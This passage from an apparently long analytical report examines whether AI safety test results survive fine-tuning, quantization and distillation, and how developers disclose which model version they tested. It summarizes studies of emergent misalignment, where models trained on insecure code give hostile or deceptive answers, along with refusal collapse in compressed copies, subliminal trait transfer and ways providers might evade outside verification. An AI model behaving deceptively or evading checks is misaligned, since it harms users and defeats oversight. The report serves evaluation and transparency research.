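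These averages are not estimates for public fine-tunes in general. For the small models, Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 derivatives of four models, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model rate their documentation. They then hand-picked a varied set from the best-documented ones, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. People who document their work well may also fine-tune more carefully than others.

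The Llama-3.2-1B average also includes the pretrained model from which Meta made the assistant, which is not a fine-tune of the assistant. Without that model, the average loss on cyber misuse shrinks from 4.8 points to about 0.6. The remaining loss comes from a single copy that lost 30 points. The other six improved by about 4 points on average.

A copy's description was a poor guide to its results. One Llama copy, labelled "Abliterated" after a technique for suppressing refusals, lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests. A Qwen copy called "hh_harmful" lost 2.7 points there, but 18.6 points on accepting harmless ones. These scores are uncertain because all three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers they labelled, so differences of a point or two mean little. On the two knowledge tests, the original Llama-3.2-1B assistant averaged only 16.9 out of 100, so a copy's score could not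 fall far, but the Qwen3.5-27B copies started from 51.4 and lost 8.5 points.

When fine-tuning makes a copy lose general knowledge, the original's results become a more plausible upper bound on the copy's dangerous capabilities. This bound works for a copy trained on, say, customer complaints, provided the original's testers got past its refusals. But a copy trained on hacking exercises may be better at hacking than the original, so the original's results can't serve as an upper bound there.

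### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task sometimes changes behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 20% on eight questions they had selected for their striking answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how widespread the behaviour was.

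In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights. Any fine-tuning can weaken safety a little, so they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to isolate the effect of the security flaws. Every copy completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and an AI judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

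GPT-4o again became misaligned, with deception rising by 23 points. Among the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both random seeds tested. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed it with only one seed. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered DeepSeek's alignment score by 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size (correlation 0.67). A reassuring test on a small model would therefore be weak evidence about a larger model in the same family with the same fine-tuning.

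In the runs that produced misaligned models, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. Two checkpoints of one fine-tuning run can therefore perform almost equally well on the task but behave very differently elsewhere, so a task score is a bad proxy for behaviour. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Customers who fine-tune a closed model may not have access to the intermediate checkpoints, but for GPT-4o a much lower learning rate (smaller steps in training) removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of task performance.

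Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it "considerably more brittle than prior work may imply", because seemingly minor features of the training data strongly affected the outcome. This makes the effect less alarming as a general law of fine-tuning, but it does not help predict how a particular model will behave. If such small details determine whether behaviour shifts, a short summary of the data cannot rule out a shift.

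*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily between similar tasks than between similar subjects. Models that had learned to be bad tutors in one subject were also bad tutors in others, but the effect was much weaker when they had to critique work instead. Evaluators of a tutor fine-tuned on chemistry should therefore test it as a history tutor as well as on other kinds of chemistry question.

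A test can also miss misalignment that a repair has hidden. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three methods that developers use to prevent misalignment reduced it but did not eliminate it. Certain prompts, including harmless ones, still brought it out. A clean result on the standard questions is therefore weaker evidence of alignment in a repaired model than in one that was never misaligned.

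### Quantization

Quantization involves no new examples. It replaces each weight *w* with the nearest value on a coarser scale:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*),

where *s* is the distance between neighbouring values. Four bits allow 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The error is never more than 0.05. With eight bits there are 256 values and the error is at most 0.003. Within a layer, some weights round up and others down, so many of the errors cancel. Those that remain shift the model's output slightly at every step.

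Kadadekar compared 45 copies of small models and found nine that kept their text quality while refusing far fewer harmful requests. The comparison also shows which formats caused the drop in refusals. Most of the copies were in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. The rest used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to store the weights.

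| Format | Copies | Quality held but refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The middle column uses the study's main measure of refusals, which sometimes gave different results from the AI judge. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points on that measure while the score for text quality rose by 8.5. The 4-bit GGUF copies changed little, but most of the other 4-bit copies changed a great deal, so a customer who knows only that a model is "4-bit" does not know enough to judge which results still hold.

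Kadadekar paired each measure of text quality with each measure of safety, making 36 pairs. In every pair, better quality went with better safety in some models and with worse safety in others, so no single formula could convert a quality score into a safety score for all six models.

The screening index built from the wording of refusals did better, but the evidence for it is limited. Kadadekar refitted it 45 times, leaving out a different copy each time, and it still flagged all ten worrying copies. However, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%, and he had chosen the index's components and cut-offs after seeing all the copies. A simpler index, based only on how much the refusals' openings varied, caught nine of the ten. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the screening index before using it elsewhere.

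Measuring the models' internal activity did not help much either. Researchers can compute a direction in that activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then check whether it shifts when the model is changed. It stayed almost the same in every compressed copy that Kadadekar examined, including those that had lost many of their refusals. Han and Takahashi found something similar in a fine-tuned Qwen copy called Sushi-Coder, which lost 13 points on harmful requests even though the direction had barely moved. A model can therefore still represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts but fail to act on it.

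### Equal accuracy, different answers

In most of Singh's comparisons where compression left the score unchanged, it still changed some individual answers. Many answers can change without affecting the score. Suppose a model and its compressed copy each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. The number of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can range from zero, if both fail on the same 200, to 400, if their failures don't overlap. In general, two models with the same accuracy *a* can differ in this way on any share of questions from zero up to twice the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

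Rounding produces these swaps on questions where the model gives a right and a wrong answer nearly equal probability. If the right answer has a probability of 41% and the most likely wrong answer 40%, a slight shift can reverse their order and make the model fail the question. The same kind of shift can correct a question where the wrong answer was narrowly ahead. If the model has about as many narrow successes as narrow failures, the gains and losses cancel in the total.

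Gains and losses from changed answers cannot cancel in the same way when a rate is close to 100%. Suppose compression reverses 5% of all answers, whether right or wrong. A model that scores 50% on a knowledge test loses 2.5 points and gains 2.5, so its score stays the same. If it refuses 98% of harmful requests, its refusal rate loses 4.9 points and gains only 0.1. This simple calculation cannot explain a 68-point collapse, but it does show how compression can lower a model's refusal rate without changing its score on a knowledge test.

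### Distillation and later robustness

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The training data may be only the teacher's text, or it may include the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which gives much more information. Either way, the student has its own weights, and often its own pretraining, so none of the teacher's results can be assumed to hold for it. Similar results are plausible only for what the training copied.

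*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model inherits its teacher's safety. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose makers had built safety into its pretraining, for example by rewriting risky web pages. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. In one version, the student learned from text the teacher had written, and in another, the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities at every word. All the models also received standard safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics and measured how many harmful requests succeeded before and after.

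| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Student with standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student that learned from the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student that wrote the text, with the teacher's guidance | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Before the mathematics training, the two distilled students were almost as safe as the teacher, and about as safe as each other. Afterwards, they differed by 10 points. An ordinary safety test before that training would not have revealed this difference, because it measures a model's current behaviour, not how well that behaviour survives further training. Anyone who expects customers to fine-tune a model should also fine-tune a copy on harmless data and test it.

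Students from a different model family inherited less of the teacher's robustness. When Shang and colleagues used the same teacher for two larger Llama models, just under 12% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with 17% to 19% for the same models without the teacher. When a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than one with standard safety training, though the teacher remained much safer. The study used only one teacher, so it is unknown how much of their robustness other safety-pretrained models would pass on.

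Capability followed a different pattern from safety. The teacher averaged 27% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the student it guided averaged 48%, because the student kept what it had learned in its own pretraining. A teacher's low score therefore doesn't set an upper limit on its student's capability.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student on what remained. The student then showed the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

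Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to a shared starting point. If teacher and student began with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's moved, so the student acquires the preference too. Training on the same numbers changes the weights differently in a student that started with other weights. They found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that a shared start was necessary.

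Later work shows that it is not, although it helps a great deal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments with small models whose training histories are public. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the results were:

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the preference among those |
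|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the 19% in the last row is far above chance. The median in that row is tiny, but one student's preference rose by 61 points, so a tester could not use the median as a safe margin. Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between models of different sizes and architectures.

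Filtering the data for suspicious words may not help, because the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. These sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning is fragile and disappears when researchers fine-tune all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full fine-tuning in one small Pythia model, so the claim does not hold for every model. The LoRA paper also found that a Qwen model trained with its default system prompt did not show the trait when the test left that prompt out. A tester who uses the wrong system prompt could therefore miss a trait that the student had inherited.

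### Which results survive which change

| Result for the original | After fine-tuning | After quantization | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Often lower outside the new task, possibly higher within it | Usually close, though some small models lose quality | Depends on the student's own training as well as the teacher |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Often weaker, by an amount that varies with the seed | Little change at 5 bits or more, sometimes a collapse at 4 or fewer | Can match the teacher at first |
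| General behaviour | Can change broadly, most consistently in very large models | Little direct evidence | Some traits pass through unrelated data, mainly between closely related models |
| Robustness to later training | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Weaker than the teacher's |

The case for carrying a result over is strongest for capability results when a model is quantized. Rounding the weights adds no knowledge, and Singh's comparisons rarely detected a difference, although most were inconclusive. The original model's score is a reasonable upper bound for the quantized copy, but only if refusals did not lower that score.

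Refusals are the first thing to retest after any of the three operations, since they changed without warning in both the fine-tuning and the quantization studies. Changes in general behaviour are harder to test for because they may appear only with certain prompts or kinds of task. A new owner who knows what the training data looked like and the system prompt used with it can at least choose tests that resemble them.

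### How much small open models can show

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that raise the greatest safety concerns. Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion parameters, and the Pythia models have 160 million. Large models may tolerate rounding better, and their developers have the resources for more thorough safety training. It would be unreasonable to assume that compressing a frontier model would cause the same 68-point loss of refusals seen in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

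The objection is weaker against the negative findings. A developer who skips a safety test because text quality held steady is assuming that safety held steady too, and the small models show that this is not always true. To make that assumption for large models, the developer needs evidence from large models. A change is also not always safer in a larger model. Emergent misalignment was most consistent in the largest open models and also appeared in GPT-4o.

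The fall in harmful compliance in GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, suggests that a provider can offset the damage from fine-tuning, but Fraser and colleagues could not tell whether the safeguards acted during training or when the model answered. If they acted when the model answered, the weights might be just as damaged as those of the open models, with a filter blocking harmful answers. Outsiders also cannot compare a closed model with a compressed copy of it unless the provider offers both. The provider has both sets of weights and can run its automated safety tests on each. Results from such paired tests on a few large models would do more to settle the objection than another study of small ones.

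## What developers disclose about the version they tested

A developer that has every version of a model can run the same tests on all of them, but everyone else depends on what the developer publishes. To judge whether a result carries over, outsiders need to know which version the developer tested, how it differs from the one people use, which results the developer measured again after the change, and why it did not repeat the others. This information would usually fit on a page, and the developer can supply it without revealing weights or test questions.

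### What fails without each fact

If the developer does not name the version it tested, readers cannot match scores to a model. Suppose an early checkpoint resists 80% of jailbreaks and solves 20% of hacking tasks, while a later one resists 95% and solves 35%. A model card that reports the early hacking score with the later jailbreak score matches neither checkpoint and would make the model look safer than either one was.

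Readers can use a description of the change to judge which results to distrust. When OpenAI launched two smaller models in September 2026, it wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained them with "similar methods" to GPT-6 Astra. That is a reason to expect broadly similar behaviour, but it does not help readers decide what to retest. OpenAI was more specific in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, where it wrote that it had optimized the August version for everyday chats and therefore kept it out of Work and Codex. Readers can infer that the July and August versions are likely to differ on long coding tasks.

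If a card doesn't list which tests the developer repeated on the new version, readers may mistake an old result for a new one. A score of 15% for both versions is evidence that they are similar only if the developer tested both, rather than testing one and copying the figure.

When a developer explains why it skipped a test, outsiders can check its reasoning. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests on the August version of Sol and relied on other scores instead, so a sceptical reader can examine whether those scores track self-improvement. If a developer gives no reason, outsiders cannot tell a considered decision from an oversight.

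Four OpenAI releases show how much practice varies:

| Release | Version tested | Difference from other versions | Results measured on this version | Reason for not repeating others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, first card | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| o1, revised card | Two named checkpoints | Better instruction following and formatting | Listed by type of test | Same base model, incremental changes |
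| o3-pro | No card | More computation | None | Not stated at release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Named by month | Optimized for everyday chats | Given in tables | Similar scores on other tests |

### "May vary slightly"

OpenAI has used this phrase for two different things. In the o1 card, it described the difference between the tested model and the production model. In the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6, it refers to older models included for comparison, whose scores may differ from those at launch. OpenAI does not quantify the difference in either case, so a reader who can tolerate a difference of 5 points cannot tell whether "slightly" means 1 point or 10.

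In the August card, OpenAI also advises readers more broadly not to compare its new results directly with scores from earlier cards, unless the new tables include them, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The advice is sound, but it means that outsiders can't reliably compare two versions using their separate cards and need the developer to run the old model on the new test.

Even when OpenAI does this, its wording can suggest more than the data support. It says Sol performs "comparably" to the previous ChatGPT model on most kinds of disallowed content, and explains that "comparably" means no statistically significant difference. The lack of a significant difference does not by itself show that the two models are equivalent. A confidence interval for each difference would let readers check whether it falls within the margin they consider acceptable.

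OpenAI found a statistically significant decline on simulated conversations about self-harm. It also reported that undesirable responses had not increased in its online experiments, and said it would investigate why the results differed. The online result may well be the better guide to ordinary use, but nobody else can repeat those experiments because they involved OpenAI's own users.

### Three versions of GPT-6 Luna

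GPT-6 Luna had been through three versions by the end of October 2026. OpenAI first described it on September 22, in an appendix to the card for GPT-6 Astra. On October 7, OpenAI brought new versions of Sol and Luna to ordinary ChatGPT conversations and published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The models behind Work and Codex did not change, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. On October 29, OpenAI replaced the Luna in ChatGPT with a version that gives shorter and less flattering answers, and published an addendum to an existing card.

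The addendum reports several declines. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives these scores, for which higher is better:

| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

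The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so readers can see the direction of the change but cannot calculate precisely whether it exceeds a given margin.

For MentalHealthBench they can do better, because OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the older score is equally precise and the two are independent, the standard error of the difference is

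√(0.97² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.37 points.

The drop of 3.05 points is 2.2 times its standard error. If there were no real change, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. So the decline is probably real, and between roughly 0.4 and 5.7 points.

The health scores need more care because OpenAI adjusts them for answer length. The average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. In August, OpenAI deducted 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. If it used the same rule in October, the new version lost about 2.3 fewer points to the adjustment, and its unadjusted score fell by about 4.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the adjusted score. The adjusted score is useful for comparing models that write at different lengths, but readers need the unadjusted score to judge how much health information the new version leaves out.

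This is a good addendum by the standard of the four facts. OpenAI identified both versions by date, explained the update's purpose, repeated relevant tests and confirmed that the safeguards were the same. The main omission, oddly, is comparative results on flattery. Infobae cites the technology site Mixed, which noted that OpenAI's announcement included none. Readers therefore learned more about the update's side effects than about whether it achieved its purpose.

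### Addenda that arrive late or cover a different model

A developer can publish an addendum well after the update it describes. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its responses to people in distress, but did not publish the comparison with the August version until October 27, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For those 24 days, outsiders who relied on the August results would have greatly underestimated how well the model handled such conversations. That error was on the cautious side, but an update that made the responses worse could have been disclosed just as late.

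OpenAI sometimes uses an addendum for a model with a new name. For example, it documented GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026). The contents list includes jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), health, factual errors and several tests of alignment. Because the addendum supplements Astra's card, readers might assume that Astra's results apply to Terra wherever the addendum gives none for Terra. That assumption needs support, since the two models differ in size and generation.

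A developer can revise a model's card without changing the model. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on September 22 and noted this in the change log of the Astra card. Without that note, someone comparing an early copy of the card with a later one could have mistaken a revised test for a revised model. Numbering the versions of tests would help prevent this confusion as much as numbering the versions of models.

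Outside reviews go out of date in the same way. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin assesses the training data summaries that developers publish. Its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) scored OpenAI's July summary at 87 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. The lab assessed the summary on August 4, two days before OpenAI released the August version of Luna. A high score for the July summary is not evidence of what data went into the August update.

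### The STREAM standard

So far these examples come mostly from one company, and OpenAI publishes more about its versions than many others do. A common standard makes it possible to compare companies. McCaslin and colleagues proposed one in 2025 called STREAM, which covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and three of them concern the tested variant directly. A report should specify:

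- the exact model version or versions tested
- the safeguards active during the test, and any changes the testers made to work around them
- the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods used to bring out the model's ability, in sufficient detail.

Other criteria help readers apply a margin. To meet them, a developer must report the number of questions, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the results that would have led it to a different conclusion.

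Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged each criterion, and all three then settled disagreements by discussion or, occasionally, a vote. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies had not been trying to meet it.

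For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave the requested information in full or in part for at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report gave it in full. For any single test, each report generally met far fewer criteria, even counting those met only in part. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 that applied, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. Reporting also varied between tests in the same document, with OpenAI meeting 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats.

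None of the reports fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities. This matters when applying a result to another version, because a score obtained with weak prompts may be a poor measure of either version's real ability. The reports also did not specify what evidence would have overturned their conclusions, so readers could not tell how much a result would have to change to alter the decision.

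One case that Reed and colleagues examined shows how a missing detail can make two models falsely appear equivalent. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a test of dangerous virology knowledge in which the model chose one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder form in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form may not have been able to measure o3's improvement. A reader of OpenAI's card could reasonably have concluded that o1's virology results still described o3, and would have missed the 9-point gain.

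OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer form, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out. But readers had no way to know how much the choice of form mattered.

Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, so the industry as a whole probably disclosed less in 2025 than their findings suggest. Their general impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Their comparison also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, leaving out red teaming and studies with human participants, the kinds of test that OpenAI did not repeat on the final o3-mini.

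### What the Future of Life Institute recorded

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at eight developers and recorded whether the final rounds of safety evaluations used the released version. It recorded that they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and one of three Chinese models. It recorded nothing on this point for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4.

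A blank entry does not show that Google or Meta tested some other version. A positive entry may not cover every test, because "final rounds" allows for earlier rounds on other checkpoints, and a company could meet the description even if outside experts worked on an older one. The Institute placed the entries under biological and chemical risk, so they may not apply to tests of hacking or deception. To use the entries, a reader would still need a list of the tests and the version used in each.

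Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but the Institute also found no description of the tests' methods or scope. Readers did not know what Meta had measured, so confirming which version it tested would have added little.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Naming the version correctly does not help much if the developer tested many versions and reported only the one that did best. A famous case involves LMArena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

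When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for the Maverick model, which put it second on LMArena. The rating was for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta said so in its announcement, though not prominently, and LMArena later said that Meta should have made this clearer. The version people could download had different weights and training, so the 1417 rating did not measure it. When LMArena tested that version, it ranked around 32nd.

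A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by a team from Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Cohere develops competing models. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could submit more models. The statistical problem is the same whoever is right about fairness.

Suppose the 27 variants are equally good, and each measured score equals the true score plus a normally distributed error. The highest of the 27 errors is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above zero, so a developer who publishes the highest score overstates the model's performance by about 2 standard errors without falsifying any data.

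To convert this into rating points, assume that a model faces opponents of its own strength, whose ratings are already known, and that there are no ties. On the scale that LMArena uses, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and the standard error after *n* votes is about

347 / √*n*.

With 1,200 votes the standard error is 10 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would appear 20 points better than it is. A true 20-point lead would mean winning only about 53% of votes. An error of that size can change the order of closely ranked models, but it cannot explain a fall from second place to 32nd. The difference between the two versions of Maverick is a much better explanation.

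| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

In practice variants differ, so trying several is a sensible way to find a good one. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is also 10 points, the winner's measured rating will be about 28 points above the average variant's. Half of that lead is real, and the other half is measurement error that new votes for the winner alone would correct. A reader who has only the published score cannot correct for it without knowing how many variants were tested.

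Developers can also select which test results to report. If two versions are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 independent benchmarks, using the usual 5% two-sided test, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Publishing only that result would make an update look effective when it did nothing. Selecting a favourable harness or number of attempts has a similar effect. Developers can avoid this by choosing the tests and settings beforehand and reporting every result, or at least how many there were.

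### Checking which model a provider serves

Even if a developer names the tested version and reports everything, customers cannot see which weights run on the provider's servers. They can only send prompts and examine the answers.

For a model with public weights, an outsider can run the original and compare its answers with the provider's. A single pair of answers reveals little because language models usually choose words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin therefore treated the question as a comparison of two distributions in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and measures how similar they are:

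*D* = *S*(provider, provider) + *S*(original, original) − 2 × *S*(provider, original).

Here *S* is the average similarity of two answers, for instance the share of positions at which they have the same character. If two answers from the provider match at 60% of positions on average, and two from the original also match at 60%, but a provider answer and an original answer match at only 50%, then *D* is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If both sources use the same model, *D* should be close to zero.

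To decide whether 0.2 is too large to be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "provider" and "original" among the answers many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of shuffles give a value at least as large, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. With about 10 answers per prompt, the researchers' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried, including quantization and fine-tuning. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 produced answers that did not match those from Meta's weights.

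The 11 services were not necessarily worse or less safe, because the test detects a difference without identifying its cause or showing whether it affects any particular result. For example, a hidden system prompt changes the answers without changing the weights. After a positive result, the next step is to repeat the important evaluations on the service itself.

Closed models are harder to check because outsiders cannot run the original themselves. They can save a model's answers on the day of release and compare later answers with them, which may reveal an unannounced update. But this method cannot show that the released model was the one described in the system card. An outsider who began collecting o1's answers at launch could not have compared the released checkpoint with the near-final one.

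Small changes take many samples to detect. If a model's chance of answering "yes" to a question rises from 50% to 60%, a tester needs about 390 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Providers often introduce an update gradually. If only 10% of requests go to the new version, the overall rate of "yes" answers rises by 1 percentage point, and the tester needs about 39,000 answers from before the rollout and another 39,000 from during it. Using many different prompts reduces the number of answers needed per prompt, but detecting a difference a tenth as large still takes about a hundred times as much data.

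A change can also be large but narrow. If it affects only one prompt in 1,000, a tester who picks 100 prompts at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. Changes to safeguards tend to be narrow, since a new classifier may alter only the answers to questions about pathogens. The tester can include such questions, but too many may get the account flagged, and the model may then behave differently for that account, as with Astra.

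Daily monitoring also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day on an unchanged model, has a 79% chance of raising at least one alarm in 30 days. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. None of these methods works against a provider that recognizes the test prompts and sends them to the documented model.

A developer could make verification easier by publishing a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. For public weights, anyone can compare this hash with that of a downloaded file. For closed weights, an auditor with server access could make the same comparison and tell the public whether the versions match without revealing anything else about them. The hash covers only the weights, so the auditor would also have to check the system prompt and safeguards.

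### Safety cards for derivative models

For models with public weights, the original developer cannot document every change because it often doesn't know who has made one. Chae, Kim and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, that whoever changes a model should write new safety documentation for it.

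Researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields that the researchers counted as safety-specific. How thoroughly a model was documented depended mainly on who had made it, and popular models were documented no more thoroughly than others.

Their keyword counts probably overstate how much safety information the cards contain. They found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in 256 models' cards, but their list for that category includes any word beginning "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's "coding capabilities" would count. The counts still support the main complaint, since almost half the cards contained no terms from even this broad list.

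Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with a section on ancestry. In it, the maker of a derivative would name the base model and its exact checkpoint, say whether they merged models or trained further, and disclose any other model whose outputs they used as training data. A list of base models doesn't show distillation, so this last item could warn readers about inherited traits they would otherwise have no reason to look for.

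Another section states that the results apply "only to this specific release" and checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. They may refer to the original card but not copy it verbatim, and should say which parts remain valid. Chae and colleagues recommend at least spot-checking the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor.

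The gaps in compliance between fine-tuned copies that differed only in their random seed support this rule. But the rule is stricter than necessary for an unaltered copy. If a matching hash shows that the weights are identical, the original's results for the model itself still hold and don't need to be repeated.

The template's list of changes that require a new evaluation includes distillation, synthetic data, merging and alignment retraining, but not quantization, which made some small models stop refusing most of the requests they used to refuse. The statement about a specific release arguably covers compressed copies too, but a hobbyist who is only making a file smaller may not think of the result as a new release.

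Quantitative benchmarks are optional in the template because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. Readers can use the origins to identify what might have changed, but they need measurements to know how much. The template does have fields for observed behaviour, such as the share of direct harmful requests the model refuses, and for the size of the test. A maker who fills in those fields for both the original and the derivative would give readers most of what they need to apply a margin.

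The obvious objection to mandatory disclosure is its cost. Another is that mandatory disclosures to consumers often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues accept this but argue that people who build on models are more expert than ordinary consumers. That is true of companies, but the argument is less convincing for someone who fine-tunes a model over a weekend and uploads it, and who may complete the disclosure without running any tests. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may report selectively, and suggest third-party audits and checks by the hosting platforms.

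Platforms such as Hugging Face could do part of the work by running a short, automated refusal test on each popular derivative and publishing the result next to the original's. This would miss subtle problems, but it would detect a large drop in refusals and would not depend on the maker being willing to run the test and report the result honestly.

### Developers' reasons for saying less

Speed is one reason for limited disclosure. OpenAI updated Luna twice in October 2026, and repeating weeks of expert testing each time would be impractical and could delay improvements that people need, such as better responses to users in distress. This justifies running fewer tests, but not omitting which results are from earlier versions, because the developer already knows which checkpoint it used for each test and can write that down in minutes.

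Security is a better reason for withholding some details. A full account of how testers obtained dangerous answers, or a precise description of what a classifier blocks, could help attackers obtain such answers, but the name of a checkpoint would not. Reed and colleagues accept the security concern and suggest that developers give the full details to an independent third party, who can then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. STREAM counts a withheld detail as reported if the developer explains that it is sensitive and provides such confirmation.

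A detailed list of changes between two versions could also reveal trade secrets, such as a training method that may be very valuable to competitors. But readers mainly need to know which behaviours the update was meant to affect and how much the measured scores changed. OpenAI provided most of this information for Luna on October 29 without explaining how it had made the answers shorter.

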